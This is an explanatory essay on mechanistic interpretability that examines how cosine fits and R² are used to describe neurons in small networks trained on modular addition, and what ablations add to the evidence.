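# Fitting cosine curves to trained neurons, and what R² shows about mechanism

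## What a cosine fit to a neuron is, and what R² measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, using its weights and internal values as evidence. Much of the early work concerned small networks that do arithmetic, where researchers know every right answer and can test the network on every question. Researchers have repeatedly found that a single neuron's input, plotted against the numbers the network is adding, looks like a cosine wave. They fit a cosine formula to the neuron and report R², or explained variance, which is the share of the neuron's variation that the formula accounts for. They then take a high R² as support for an account of how the network adds. People often use R² to support broader claims than its exact meaning justifies.

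### The task and the neuron

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, called the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on this task with p = 67. The network has 24 neurons, which makes it small enough to describe in full.

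The operands a and b each enter the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 67 entries with a 1 in the position of the number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a neuron's input weights and summing the products gives the single weight at that position, so the weights act as a lookup table with one entry per number. The neuron's preactivation is the entry for a plus the entry for b. The ReLU function then turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the activation. A second set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 67 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

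Write N(a, b) for the preactivation, and u and v for the lookup tables of the two operands. Then

N(a, b) = u(a) + v(b).

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) starts from this form, which holds for any first-layer neuron that receives one-hot inputs directly. The network of Pearce and colleagues uses one table for both operands, so u and v are the same. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, stacked the two one-hot vectors into one list of 2p entries, which gives each operand its own table. Neither architecture determines what the tables contain. They hold noise at the start of training. Pearce and colleagues found that by the end, each neuron's table rises and falls several times as the input goes from 0 to 66.

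Cosines suit the task because they can wrap around. A cosine that completes a whole number of cycles every p steps has the same value at p as at 0, and p and 0 are the same number modulo p. Gromov worked out by hand a set of cosine weights that solve the task.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, first turn each number into a learned vector, and an attention layer then mixes the vectors before they reach any neuron. If the mixing proportions are constant, as in the transformers that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues analyzed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the preactivation is still a function of a plus a function of b. If the network computes the proportions from the operands, the contribution of a can depend on b, and the preactivation can include products of the two. This difference determines what a cosine fit could miss.

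### From a table of values to a fitted curve

To fit a cosine to each neuron in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) first ran their networks on every pair of operands and wrote the neuron's preactivations into a square matrix, with a row for each a and a column for each b. For their modulus, p = 59, the matrix has 3,481 entries. They then applied a two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and took the strongest frequency as the neuron's frequency. Frequency is the number of cycles, k, that a wave completes over the p inputs. A cosine with k cycles and one with p − k cycles take the same values at whole numbers, so an odd modulus allows only (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, which is 29 for p = 59 and 33 for p = 67.

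With the frequency in hand, set w = 2πk/p and fit

N(a, b) ≈ m + A cos(wa + α) + B cos(wb + β),

where m is the neuron's mean, A and B are amplitudes, and α and β are phases (how far each cosine is shifted). This is the degree-one fit. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, call a neuron of this kind a simple neuron, and in their definition both amplitudes equal 1.

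The phases sit inside the cosines, which looks like trouble. Least squares, the method that picks the parameters with the smallest total squared error, is easy only when each unknown multiplies a known function. The addition formula for cosines removes the difficulty:

A cos(wa + α) = (A cos α) cos(wa) − (A sin α) sin(wa).

For a fixed frequency, cos(wa) and sin(wa) are just known columns of numbers. The fit becomes

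N(a, b) ≈ m + c₁ cos(wa) + c₂ sin(wa) + c₃ cos(wb) + c₄ sin(wb),

which is linear in the four coefficients. It has one best solution, and a computer finds it directly, with no starting guess and no danger of settling on a merely local optimum. The amplitude comes back as A = √(c₁² + c₂²), and the phase is the angle whose cosine is c₁/A and whose sine is −c₂/A. Only the frequency remains nonlinear, and with 29 candidates one can simply try them all. The same four functions turn up in a theorem of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: if every neuron of one frequency is a simple neuron, then four columns, the cosine and sine of a and of b, suffice to rebuild the preactivations of the whole group.

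The formula has one frequency for both operands. If a neuron's table for a has frequency 5 and its table for b has frequency 12, with equal amplitudes, the neuron is perfectly periodic in each operand, but the fit captures only half of its variance.

Reordering the inputs can make the shape of a neuron's curve easier to see. McCracken and colleagues show a neuron of frequency 14 from a network with modulus 59, with b held at 5. Fourteen cycles over 59 points leave about four points per cycle, so the raw plot is jagged. They instead step through the inputs in jumps of 38, wrapping around at 59 (0, 38, 17, 55 and so on). Since 14 × 38 = 532, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 59, each jump moves the cosine forward by one fifty-ninth of a cycle, and the plot becomes a single smooth wave. The reordering changes no values, so R² stays the same, but it lets a reader see whether the curve is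 round like a cosine or has corners.

### What R² measures

Let N̂(a, b) be the fitted value and N̄ the neuron's mean over the inputs in question. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(N − N̂)² / Σ(N − N̄)².

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit that does only as well as predicting the mean. A least-squares fit cannot score below 0 on the data used to fit it, because setting all four coefficients to zero already gives 0. R² can be negative if the researcher fits the parameters on one set of inputs and scores them on another.

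On the full grid of p² pairs the definition has a simpler reading. The waves of the Fourier transform are orthogonal there: multiply any two different ones together, sum over all pairs, and the result is zero. For instance, cos(wa) times cos(wb) sums to zero, because each factor sums to zero over its own operand. Two things follow. Each coefficient depends only on its own wave, so that c₁ = (2/p²) Σ N(a, b) cos(wa), whatever other terms the formula includes. And the variance splits without overlap, in the manner of Pythagoras, into the variance of the fitted curve and the variance of the residual (what is left after subtracting the curve). A cosine of amplitude A has a mean square of A²/2, so

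R² = (A²/2 + B²/2) / Var(N).

R² on the full grid is therefore the share of the neuron's power that lies in the fitted terms, where power is the mean square of the neuron's values after subtracting their mean. This share can be computed directly from the Fourier transform, without a regression. Yip and colleagues report that for most of the 512 neurons in their main model, the largest frequency component explains more than 96% of the variance of the preactivation. The shares of different frequencies add up exactly only when the frequencies are whole numbers and the grid is complete. On a random subset of pairs, such as a training set, the waves are slightly correlated, so the shares no longer add up.

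Consider a neuron with the values

cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β) + 0.3 cos(2w(a − b)).

The two fitted cosines have a power of 1/2 each, and the extra term has a power of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The total is 1.045, so R² = 1/1.045, or about 0.96. The extra term has 30% of the amplitude of either cosine but accounts for about 4% of the variance, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. A more intuitive measure of the error is √(1 − R²), the typical size of the residual relative to that of the neuron's variation. It is about a fifth when R² = 0.96 and a tenth when R² = 0.99.

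R² would also be 0.96 if the extra term were random noise with the same power. R² measures the size of the residual but not its pattern, so it can't distinguish noise from a patterned residual that could be doing part of the computation.

A wave in a − b mixes the operands, so it cannot appear in the residual of a neuron that receives u(a) + v(b). That residual can contain only further waves in a alone or in b alone. The example fits a neuron in a deeper layer, or one behind an attention layer that computes its own proportions. In a first layer without such mixing, a high R² is evidence that the function of a and the function of b each have a single frequency, and that they share it. It is not evidence that the neuron is a sum of two such one-operand functions, because the architecture already guarantees that.

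### What chance would give

A researcher who tries 29 frequencies and keeps the best will explain some variance in anything. How much depends on the data.

Suppose the values are independent Gaussian noise and the researcher looks at only one slice, with b fixed and a running over its 59 values. Removing the mean leaves 58 degrees of freedom, and each of the 29 frequencies uses two, one for a cosine and one for a sine. A frequency therefore explains 1/29 of the variance on average, about 3.4%. The largest of the 29 shares is on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/29)/29, or 13.7%. On the full grid, the same fit has only four coefficients for 3,480 degrees of freedom, so even the best frequency explains almost none of the variance.

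| Values without structure, p = 59 | Data | Average variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, best frequency | Slice, b fixed | 14% |
| Independent noise, best two frequencies together | Slice, b fixed | 24% |
| Independent noise, best frequency | Full grid | 0.3% |
| Random tables u and v, best frequency | Full grid | 10% |
| One random table for both operands, best frequency | Full grid | 14% |

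The last two rows are the fairer comparison for a first-layer neuron. An untrained network produces a random u(a) plus a random v(b), not independent noise at every pair of operands. After the mean is removed, this sum has only 116 degrees of freedom, however many pairs the grid contains. Comparing 96% with the full-grid baseline of 0.3% therefore overstates the effect of training, because the architecture accounts for the difference between 0.3% and 10%, and training accounts for the rest.

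Either way, a high score at this modulus is not due to chance. Even on the slice, the probability that the best frequency would explain more than 90% of the variance in noise is below one in 10²⁶. Noise scores higher when the modulus is small. At p = 7 there are three frequencies, and the best explains 61% of the variance in noise on a slice. At p = 3 there is only one frequency, and it fits any three values perfectly.

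### Near-cosines

R² is surprisingly weak at distinguishing a cosine from other regular curves with the same period, which are the serious alternatives. Noise is easier to rule out, since nobody who has looked at the plots thinks that the neurons are noise.

A triangle wave consists only of straight lines and sharp corners, yet a cosine fits it with an R² of nearly 0.99. A triangle wave of height 1 has a power of 1/3. The first term of its Fourier series is a cosine of amplitude 8/π², which has a power of 32/π⁴, so R² is the ratio of the two powers, 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The error is largest at the corners, where the triangle reaches 1 and the best cosine reaches only 0.81. For a chain of parabolas with one corner per cycle, R² is 90/π⁴, or about 0.92, and for a square wave it is about 0.81. These figures are for continuous curves, but they barely change at p = 59, because the grid samples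 each cycle finely enough after the reordering. They also apply to two operands, since fitting cosines to the sum of a triangle wave in a and a triangle wave in b loses the same share of power from each.

An R² of 0.98 thus shows that a neuron's curve is periodic and fairly smooth, with one hump per period. Distinguishing a cosine from other such curves requires looking at the residual. If the curve is a triangle wave, the residual clearly shows a wave at three times the main frequency with one ninth of the main amplitude, then one at five times the main frequency with one twenty-fifth of the main amplitude.

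### Choices that move the number

Papers differ in what they include when they calculate R² for these neurons, and these choices can change R² by more than the difference between a good fit and a bad one.

The choice between a slice and the full grid matters most. If a neuron's preactivation is cos(w(a + b)), fixing b leaves an exact cosine of a with a shifted phase, so a fit on the slice gives R² = 1. On the full grid the degree-one fit gives R² = 0, because cos(w(a + b)) is orthogonal to all four of the fitted functions. R² on a slice therefore can't distinguish a neuron that has combined the operands from one that has only added two separate cosines, and many of the arguments about how networks do modular addition depend on that distinction. R² also changes in less extreme cases. The neuron with the 0.3 term above has an R² of 0.96 on the full grid and 0.92 on a slice, where one of its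 two main cosines is constant and adds no variance.

Preactivations and activations also give different R² values. Suppose a preactivation is the sum of two cosines with equal amplitudes, so that a degree-one fit has an R² of 1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a degree-one fit to the resulting activation has an R² of only 0.74 on the full grid. The remaining variance comes from the kink at zero, which creates waves in a + b and a − b and weaker waves at higher frequencies. A degree-two fit, which adds the four products of a cosine or sine of a with a cosine or sine of b, recovers most of this variance and has an R² of 0.96. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fitted degree-two formulas to activations and found that the formulas explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of 512 neurons. Their 85% threshold and the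 96% of Yip and colleagues refer to different quantities, so they don't show that one network is more cosine-like than the other.

Comparing R² values also requires taking into account the number of terms, because adding a term can never lower R² on the data used for the fit. McCracken and colleagues report R² both for a single sine and for a sum of two sines of different frequency, and the advantage of the second sine fades as the networks get wider. Having both values is more informative than having either alone, because a second frequency that barely raises R² is evidence that the neuron contains little of it. For multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks with no attention, they also use a more restrictive formula in which both operands have the same phase. A high R² with this formula is more informative than the same R² from a fit with four free coefficients.

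How well cosines appear to fit also depends on which neurons a paper shows. In the width experiment above, McCracken and colleagues kept only networks with essentially perfect accuracy and deleted as "dead" any neuron whose largest preactivation was below 0.01. Deleting dead neurons seems harmless, since there is nothing to explain about a neuron that never fires. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) selects much more heavily in GPT-J, a large pretrained language model. The layers it studies hold 27 × 16,384 neurons, or about 442,000. It models 4,587 of them, roughly 1%, chosen by attribution patching, a technique that uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the output. Its results on how well cosines fit therefore apply to those selected neurons. In the most extreme case, a paper shows a single illustrative neuron, which a researcher may have picked because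 it looked good.

Finally, summarizing many neurons with a single mean R² can hide the ones that a cosine fits badly. A mean of 0.97 over 512 neurons is compatible with 500 neurons at 0.99 and 12 at 0.1, and those 12 may be the interesting ones. Histograms such as those of Yip and colleagues avoid this problem. So does a count of neurons above a threshold, if someone also examines what the neurons below it do.

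None of these choices makes R² depend on amplitude. Multiplying or dividing all of a neuron's values by 100 leaves R² unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the error term scale together. A mean R² across neurons therefore weights low-amplitude and high-amplitude neurons equally. Amplitude alone would not be a good measure of importance either, because with ReLU one can double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights without changing the network's behaviour.

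### Four claims

Researchers use cosine fits to support four claims, some of which go much further beyond the fit than others.

The claim most closely tied to R² is that the neuron's values follow this formula. R² is direct evidence for that claim, within the limits that the triangle wave sets. Theory does not guarantee the claim, so it needs checking in each network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* gives a case in which training one neuron on the task does not lead to a single frequency. The paper concludes only that training does not force this outcome, and it leaves room for Fourier structure with several frequencies at once.

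Claiming that the network runs a particular algorithm is more ambitious, because an algorithm includes what happens after the ReLU, such as how the output weights combine the neurons and why the right answer ends up with the highest logit. A formula for the preactivation doesn't describe these steps. Yip and colleagues made this point against Gromov, whose evidence they describe as showing only that the trained weights are roughly single-frequency, and they asked for "significantly more validation". This is slightly unfair to Gromov, who had also checked that the phases of the trained weights line up as his construction requires, but the reasoning is right. In their own work, Yip and colleagues added a relation between input and output (each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase) and a mathematical bound on how far the network's output can differ from their account.

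A cosine fit cannot show that a neuron matters to the output, which some papers need to establish, because R² does not depend on the neuron's amplitude or its outgoing weights. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found that with a standard training method, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average. At a given activation, such a neuron has little effect on the output, even if it fits a cosine perfectly. Evidence that a neuron matters has to come from an intervention, such as removing it or replacing its values, or at least from its outgoing weights.

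The remaining claim is that a representation is shared between two networks, or between two kinds of input to the same network. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, compares the preactivations of neuron 70 over all pairs of operands with the pattern that Gromov's construction predicts for frequency 11. The match is near-perfect, and the paper takes it to suggest that the model implements the circuit already known from the literature. But cosines are very common in networks that do modular addition. Two networks can both contain neurons that closely fit cosines of frequency 11 and still differ in how many such neurons they have, how the phases are arranged and how the output weights combine them. Within one network, sharing would mean that the same neurons keep the same frequency and phases when the kind of input changes. Fitting each kind of input separately does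 not test this, because the phases can differ between fits.

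## The first accounts of 2023: a constructed network and a reverse-engineered transformer

Later work on cosine-shaped neurons builds on two papers from January 2023. Both tried to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorized its training examples. Gromov wrote down cosine weights that solve modular addition and checked whether training produces similar ones. Nanda and colleagues started from a trained transformer and worked backwards to its algorithm. Gromov cites an August 2022 blog post where the transformer analysis first appeared, so the two accounts were not entirely independent.

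### A network built by hand

Gromov's network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a single frequency k, and its two lookup tables are cosines of that frequency with separate phases. With w = 2πk/p, the preactivation is

cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β),

so a degree-one fit to any neuron has an R² of exactly 1. The activation function squares this sum instead of applying ReLU, because a square is easy to expand by hand. The output weight from the neuron to a candidate answer c is another cosine of the same frequency, cos(wc + γ). Gromov draws α and β at random for each neuron and sets γ = α + β.

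To see why this adds, write A for wa + α and B for wb + β. Squaring the preactivation gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) comes from the product 2 cos A cos B and is the first quantity in the network that depends on a + b. The output weight then multiplies each term by cos(wc + α + β). A product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum, so most terms split in two.

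| Term in the activation | The same term after multiplication by cos(wc + α + β) |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(wc + α + β) |
| ½ cos 2A | ¼ cos(w(2a − c) + α − β) + ¼ cos(w(2a + c) + 3α + β) |
| ½ cos 2B | ¼ cos(w(2b − c) − α + β) + ¼ cos(w(2b + c) + α + 3β) |
| cos(A + B) | ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2α + 2β) |
| cos(A − B) | ½ cos(w(a − b − c) − 2β) + ½ cos(w(a − b + c) + 2α) |

Of the nine terms on the right, only ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) contains no phase. It peaks at the correct answer in every neuron, so its total there grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The other eight terms peak in different places in different neurons, so they largely cancel. With N neurons of one frequency, the useful terms add up to N/2 at the correct answer, while the rest typically add up to about √N. With four neurons, both totals are about 2, so the correct answer can't be picked out reliably,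 but with 400 neurons the useful terms add up to 200 and the rest to about 20.

One frequency is still not enough, because cos(w(a + b − c)) is also close to its maximum at some wrong answers. Gromov therefore uses every frequency. The sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and −½ at every other. For p = 97, the modulus in Gromov's plots, the sum at the correct answer is 48.

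### Why a perfect fit leaves the algorithm open

A single neuron of this network cannot add on its own. For a given a and b, it contributes its activation times a fixed list of p output weights to the logits. The activation is a square, so it is never negative and cannot reverse the order of the list. The neuron therefore gives the largest boost to the same answer whatever a and b are, and that answer is right for only one pair in p. Over all combinations of a, b and c, the useful term holds only a ninth of the power in a neuron's contribution. The argument about order also applies to ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative.

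A network can have an R² of 1 for every neuron and still fail to add. Suppose someone replaces each γ in Gromov's network with a random phase. Every preactivation is still an exact sum of two cosines, so every R² is still 1. But the useful term becomes ½ cos(w(a + b − c) + α + β − γ), which now cancels like the others, and accuracy drops to about chance. Accuracy depends on the relation between input and output phases, which a fit to preactivations doesn't measure.

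Gromov examined the values of α + β − γ in trained networks and found that they cluster strongly around zero, more tightly with AdamW, a common training method, than with plain gradient descent. They don't need to be exactly zero. If their deviations from zero followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the useful term would keep 87% of its size.

The trained networks also differ from the hand-built one in ways that a cosine fit to one neuron would miss. They need fewer neurons to reach perfect accuracy. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust individual phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. The trained weights are also less purely periodic than the formula, though more training and data narrow the gap. In Gromov's tests, the same cosine weights also reach 100% accuracy with ReLU in place of the square, but the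 network has to be wider, and Gromov has no proof for that case.

A low R² doesn't rule the mechanism out either. The construction also solves other tasks, such as finding the remainder of a² + b², if the lookup tables hold cos(wa² + α) and cos(wb² + β) instead. Gromov reports that training finds these solutions too. Such a table looks like noise when plotted against a, and at p = 59 no single frequency explains even a tenth of its variance. A researcher who fitted cosines of a would therefore get a low R², although a cosine of a² fits perfectly and the network combines its neurons in the same way.

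### The transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. Four attention heads (units that move information between positions) feed a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

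The algorithm they propose reaches the same result as Gromov's. The embedding (the learned vectors for the numbers) supplies the cosines and sines of wa and wb. The attention and neuron layers multiply these to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output weights then combine these into cos(w(a + b − c)) for each candidate answer c, and the network sums the results over several frequencies w.

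Of the 56 available frequencies, the embedding has substantial weight at only six, and the later parts of the network use five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The paper calls these five the key frequencies. An example from its appendix shows why the network needs more than one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates it from the correct answer.

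Nanda and colleagues fitted trigonometric formulas at four points along this route:

- Each attention head divides its attention between a and b, and the division varies with the two numbers. A constant plus single-frequency cosines and sines of a and b explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of this variation, depending on the head.
- For the neurons they used the degree-two fits to activations that explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512, each with a single key frequency.
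- They took the weighted sums of neuron activations that the output weights read, two for each key frequency, and compared each with a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These single terms explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.
- They fitted the logits with a sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one per key frequency. Five coefficients explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

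The degree-two fit is to the neurons' activations rather than their preactivations, so it captures products of the two operands' waves without showing whether they came from attention or from ReLU. Two of the four attention heads create such products by multiplying a wave in their attention weights by a wave in the values they pass on. (The variation in the other two heads cancels, and Nanda and colleagues think those heads only amplify the embedding.) ReLU also creates product terms, even from a plain sum of two cosines. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* later disputed the degree-two description, reporting degree-one fits in the first layer.

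A neuron can also pass the 85% threshold because of terms that don't depend on a + b, so passing it is weaker evidence of addition than it might seem. In the idealized ReLU neuron whose preactivation is the sum of two equal cosines, a degree-one fit explains 74% of the activation's variance. The wave of a + b that the output weights need accounts for only about another 11%. Without that wave, the degree-two formula would still explain just over 85%.

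That makes the fits to the weighted sums much better evidence than the fits to individual neurons. The wave of a + b is a minor component of the idealized neuron, but it accounts for more than nine tenths of the variance in the sums over the whole layer, weighted by the output weights. One would expect this if the other terms cancel across neurons, as they do in Gromov's construction.

The 95% logit fit supports a different conclusion, that five frequencies suffice. Any score that depends only on the distance between c and a + b, regardless of direction, is exactly a constant plus a sum of the 56 available cosines. The form of the terms therefore reflects that the network gets the answers right and treats equal errors in both directions alike.

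### Which claims needed ablations

The fits described the shapes of the values inside the transformer. To test whether the transformer's performance depended on those shapes, Nanda and colleagues changed the values and measured the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained transformer | Loss |
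|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons' activations with their fitted curves | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves of a + b at key frequencies in the neurons' activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations that match key frequencies | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

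They also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any key frequency raised the loss substantially, and removing any of the others did no harm. The claim that the network depends on these five frequencies, and not on the sixth one in its embedding, rests on ablations like this because no fit could have established it.

Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted curves raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This directly tests whether what the curves miss matters in those neurons, although the other 79 kept their real activations and could have compensated. Keeping only the waves of a + b is a more demanding test, since it applies to the whole layer and discards the one-operand waves, yet it lowered the loss by 77%. The network evidently computes its answers from those waves, and the rest of the activation makes them slightly worse.

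Percentages exaggerate changes at such low losses, however, because loss shrinks exponentially as the correct answer's lead over the other scores grows. If every input behaved alike, a 77% drop would mean that a lead of between 15 and 20 had grown by about 1.5, and a 3% rise would mean that it had shrunk by 0.03. The same caution applies to a simplification the analysis relies on. Nanda and colleagues ignore the direct path that carries information around the neurons, because removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. But removing it nearly quadruples the loss, a far larger effect than that of the neuron replacement. They are probably right to ignore the path as a first approximation, but their description leaves out something the network uses.

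The ablations of the logits are also limited because they act on the final scores. They show which components of the output the network needs, but not how it computed them. A network that computed the same scores differently would respond in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) soon described a second algorithm for the task. To show how the network computes the scores, Nanda and colleagues rely on their analysis of the weights and on the interventions inside the network.

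They checked four more transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and each had three or four key frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The general account thus held up in all five networks, although the key frequencies varied and those in one network could not be used to predict those in another.

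Ablations also revealed the algorithm before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues computed the loss using only the key-frequency waves of a + b. This restricted loss began to fall at about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the loss on unseen pairs stayed high until about epoch 9,400. Between those epochs, the network had both memorized answers and a partly built method for adding. Removing the key frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs during this period, so it was already using the new method on them.

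### Checks on the whole population

Phase cancellation occurs across many neurons. Gromov had described the trained phases as roughly random. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured them more closely in a network with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on all 529 pairs for p = 23. Both operands use the same lookup table, so each neuron has one input phase φ, and Gromov's rule predicts an output phase of 2φ. The measured phases matched this prediction almost exactly.

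Every neuron had a single dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. He and colleagues then averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ across the neurons of one frequency. All the averages were close to zero, as expected if the phases are spread evenly around the circle. The averages for 2φ and 4φ matter most, because only those phases remain in the nine-term expansion when α and β both equal φ. Cancellation also requires that no neuron dominate, and the weights were similar in size across neurons.

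Evenly spaced phases are much more efficient than random ones. With a squared activation and a shared lookup table, three neurons per frequency with phases a third of a circle apart cancel every phase-dependent term exactly, whereas random phases always leave some noise. This fits Gromov's observation that trained networks need fewer neurons than random phases require.

Sharing the lookup table also makes the network give extra score to two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. Two of the terms that cancel in Gromov's network depend on α − β, which is now zero, so ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) and ¼ cos(w(2b − c)) remain in every neuron. He and colleagues prove that, with a squared activation and perfectly balanced neurons, this extra score is half of what the correct answer receives. In an online explainer of the same title, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) work through 3 + 7. The correct answer, 10, scores 10.5 in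 units set by the size of the weights. The two doubles, 6 and 14, score 4.75 each, and every other answer scores −1. He and colleagues call this majority voting, because each neuron gives high scores to its own set of answers and only the total reliably gives the right one the highest score.

The proof assumes equal numbers of neurons at every frequency, equal magnitudes and exact cancellation. The network with p = 23 nearly meets these assumptions. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies out of 56 and does not, so the exact formula for the scores doesn't apply to it, although the trigonometry behind the formula does.

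He and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to what R² measures. They trained the network with ReLU, then swapped in other activation functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. It fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with the cube or the identity function, which leaves the preactivation unchanged. This happens because ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part contributes only terms that contain a phase, and these cancel across the population, so all of the useful signal comes from |x|/2.

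A degree-one fit describes the x/2 part of the activation. In the idealized ReLU neuron, this part accounts for most of the variance, but it contributes nothing to the choice of answer once the phases are evenly spread. How much of one neuron's variance a term explains can therefore be almost unrelated to how much the term contributes to the computation.

Their theory of training also predicts that ReLU networks will not learn perfect cosines. According to the explainer, the input weights develop small additional waves at three and five times the main frequency, with a ninth and a twenty-fifth of its strength. If "strength" means amplitude, these are the same proportions as in a triangle wave, which a cosine fits almost perfectly.

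Another researcher tested the cosine formula by overwriting weights in a plain network for p = 113, which had 100 ReLU neurons and nearly perfect accuracy. The researcher correctly predicted from the shape of the input weights that the output weights would also be cosines, with the same frequency and a phase equal to the sum of the two input phases. Replacing the learned weights of more than 90% of the neurons with fitted cosines left accuracy above 80%. This is far above chance, but the drop shows that the fitted curves miss something this small network uses.

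The researcher also predicted that if the formula is a working method of addition, it should succeed without training. Networks with random frequencies and phases, and with output phases set by the rule, reached over 95% accuracy with 256 neurons and 100% with 512. This confirms for ReLU Gromov's finding that the formula is sufficient to solve the task. It can't show that a trained network relies on the formula alone, and the losses after replacement suggest that the 100-neuron network did not.

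## Replacing every neuron with its fitted curve, across a large grid of networks

Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in one transformer with fitted curves, and McCracken and colleagues did the same to whole layers of neurons in thousands of networks, probably the most systematic use of R² on neurons to date. They wanted to know whether networks trained on modular addition all learn the same method. By 2025 the published accounts suggested they don't. Zhong and colleagues had described two different algorithms, and some networks used three or four frequencies while others used every one. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm and differ only in how they carry it out.

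### One algorithm, if neurons are cosines

Their simple neuron has the form of a neuron in Gromov's construction, with the phases written as whole-number shifts, s for a and t for b. Its preactivation is

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)),

and its output weight to a candidate answer c is a positive multiple of cos(w(c − s − t)). The neuron is most active when a = s and b = t, and it gives its largest boost to the answer s + t. A fit to preactivations tests only the first of these formulas.

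The proposed algorithm is named after the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders when divided by several factors determine the number, provided that the factors share no divisor other than 1. For example, 66 = 6 × 11, and the only number from 0 to 65 that leaves 1 when divided by 6 and 3 when divided by 11 is 25. A network could therefore add modulo 66 by finding the two remainders separately and choosing the one answer that fits both. Cosines can help with this because, with a modulus of 66, a cosine of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The numbers that share such a remainder form a coset.

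If the modulus is changed to 67, which is prime, a cosine of frequency 11 no longer repeats exactly every six steps, but it nearly does. It is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 61, and 0.982 at 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers with such nearly equal values an approximate coset. In their algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a network uses a few random frequencies. The neurons of each frequency raise the scores of numbers in approximate cosets that contain the right answer, and only the right answer scores well at all the frequencies.

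They prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers are active on combinations of them. But the proof assumes that the neurons are sinusoidal. They acknowledge this, and most of their experiments are meant to justify the assumption. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later listed the simple neuron as an "Empirical Fact" and built further theorems on it, so a good deal of theory now depends on these fits.

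The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because an approximate coset may be a run of any length, up to the whole circle. Any curve with one hump per cycle is positive on a single run, so a triangle wave would satisfy the theorem as well as a cosine. It also means little that the run contains the correct answer. Let A be w(a − s) and B be w(b − t), both taken between −180 and 180 degrees. The neuron is active exactly when the sizes of A and B add up to less than 180 degrees. The correct answer lies at the angle A + B from the answer the neuron supports most strongly, so it can be anywhere on the circle except directly opposite that answer.

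The output weight at the correct answer is proportional to cos(A + B), which is negative for about half of the pairs that activate the neuron. On those pairs, the neuron pushes the correct answer's score below the average. It helps overall only because its activation is, on average, about 2.4 times as strong on the pairs where it raises that score. This is closer to the majority voting that He and colleagues describe than to each neuron narrowing down the answer.

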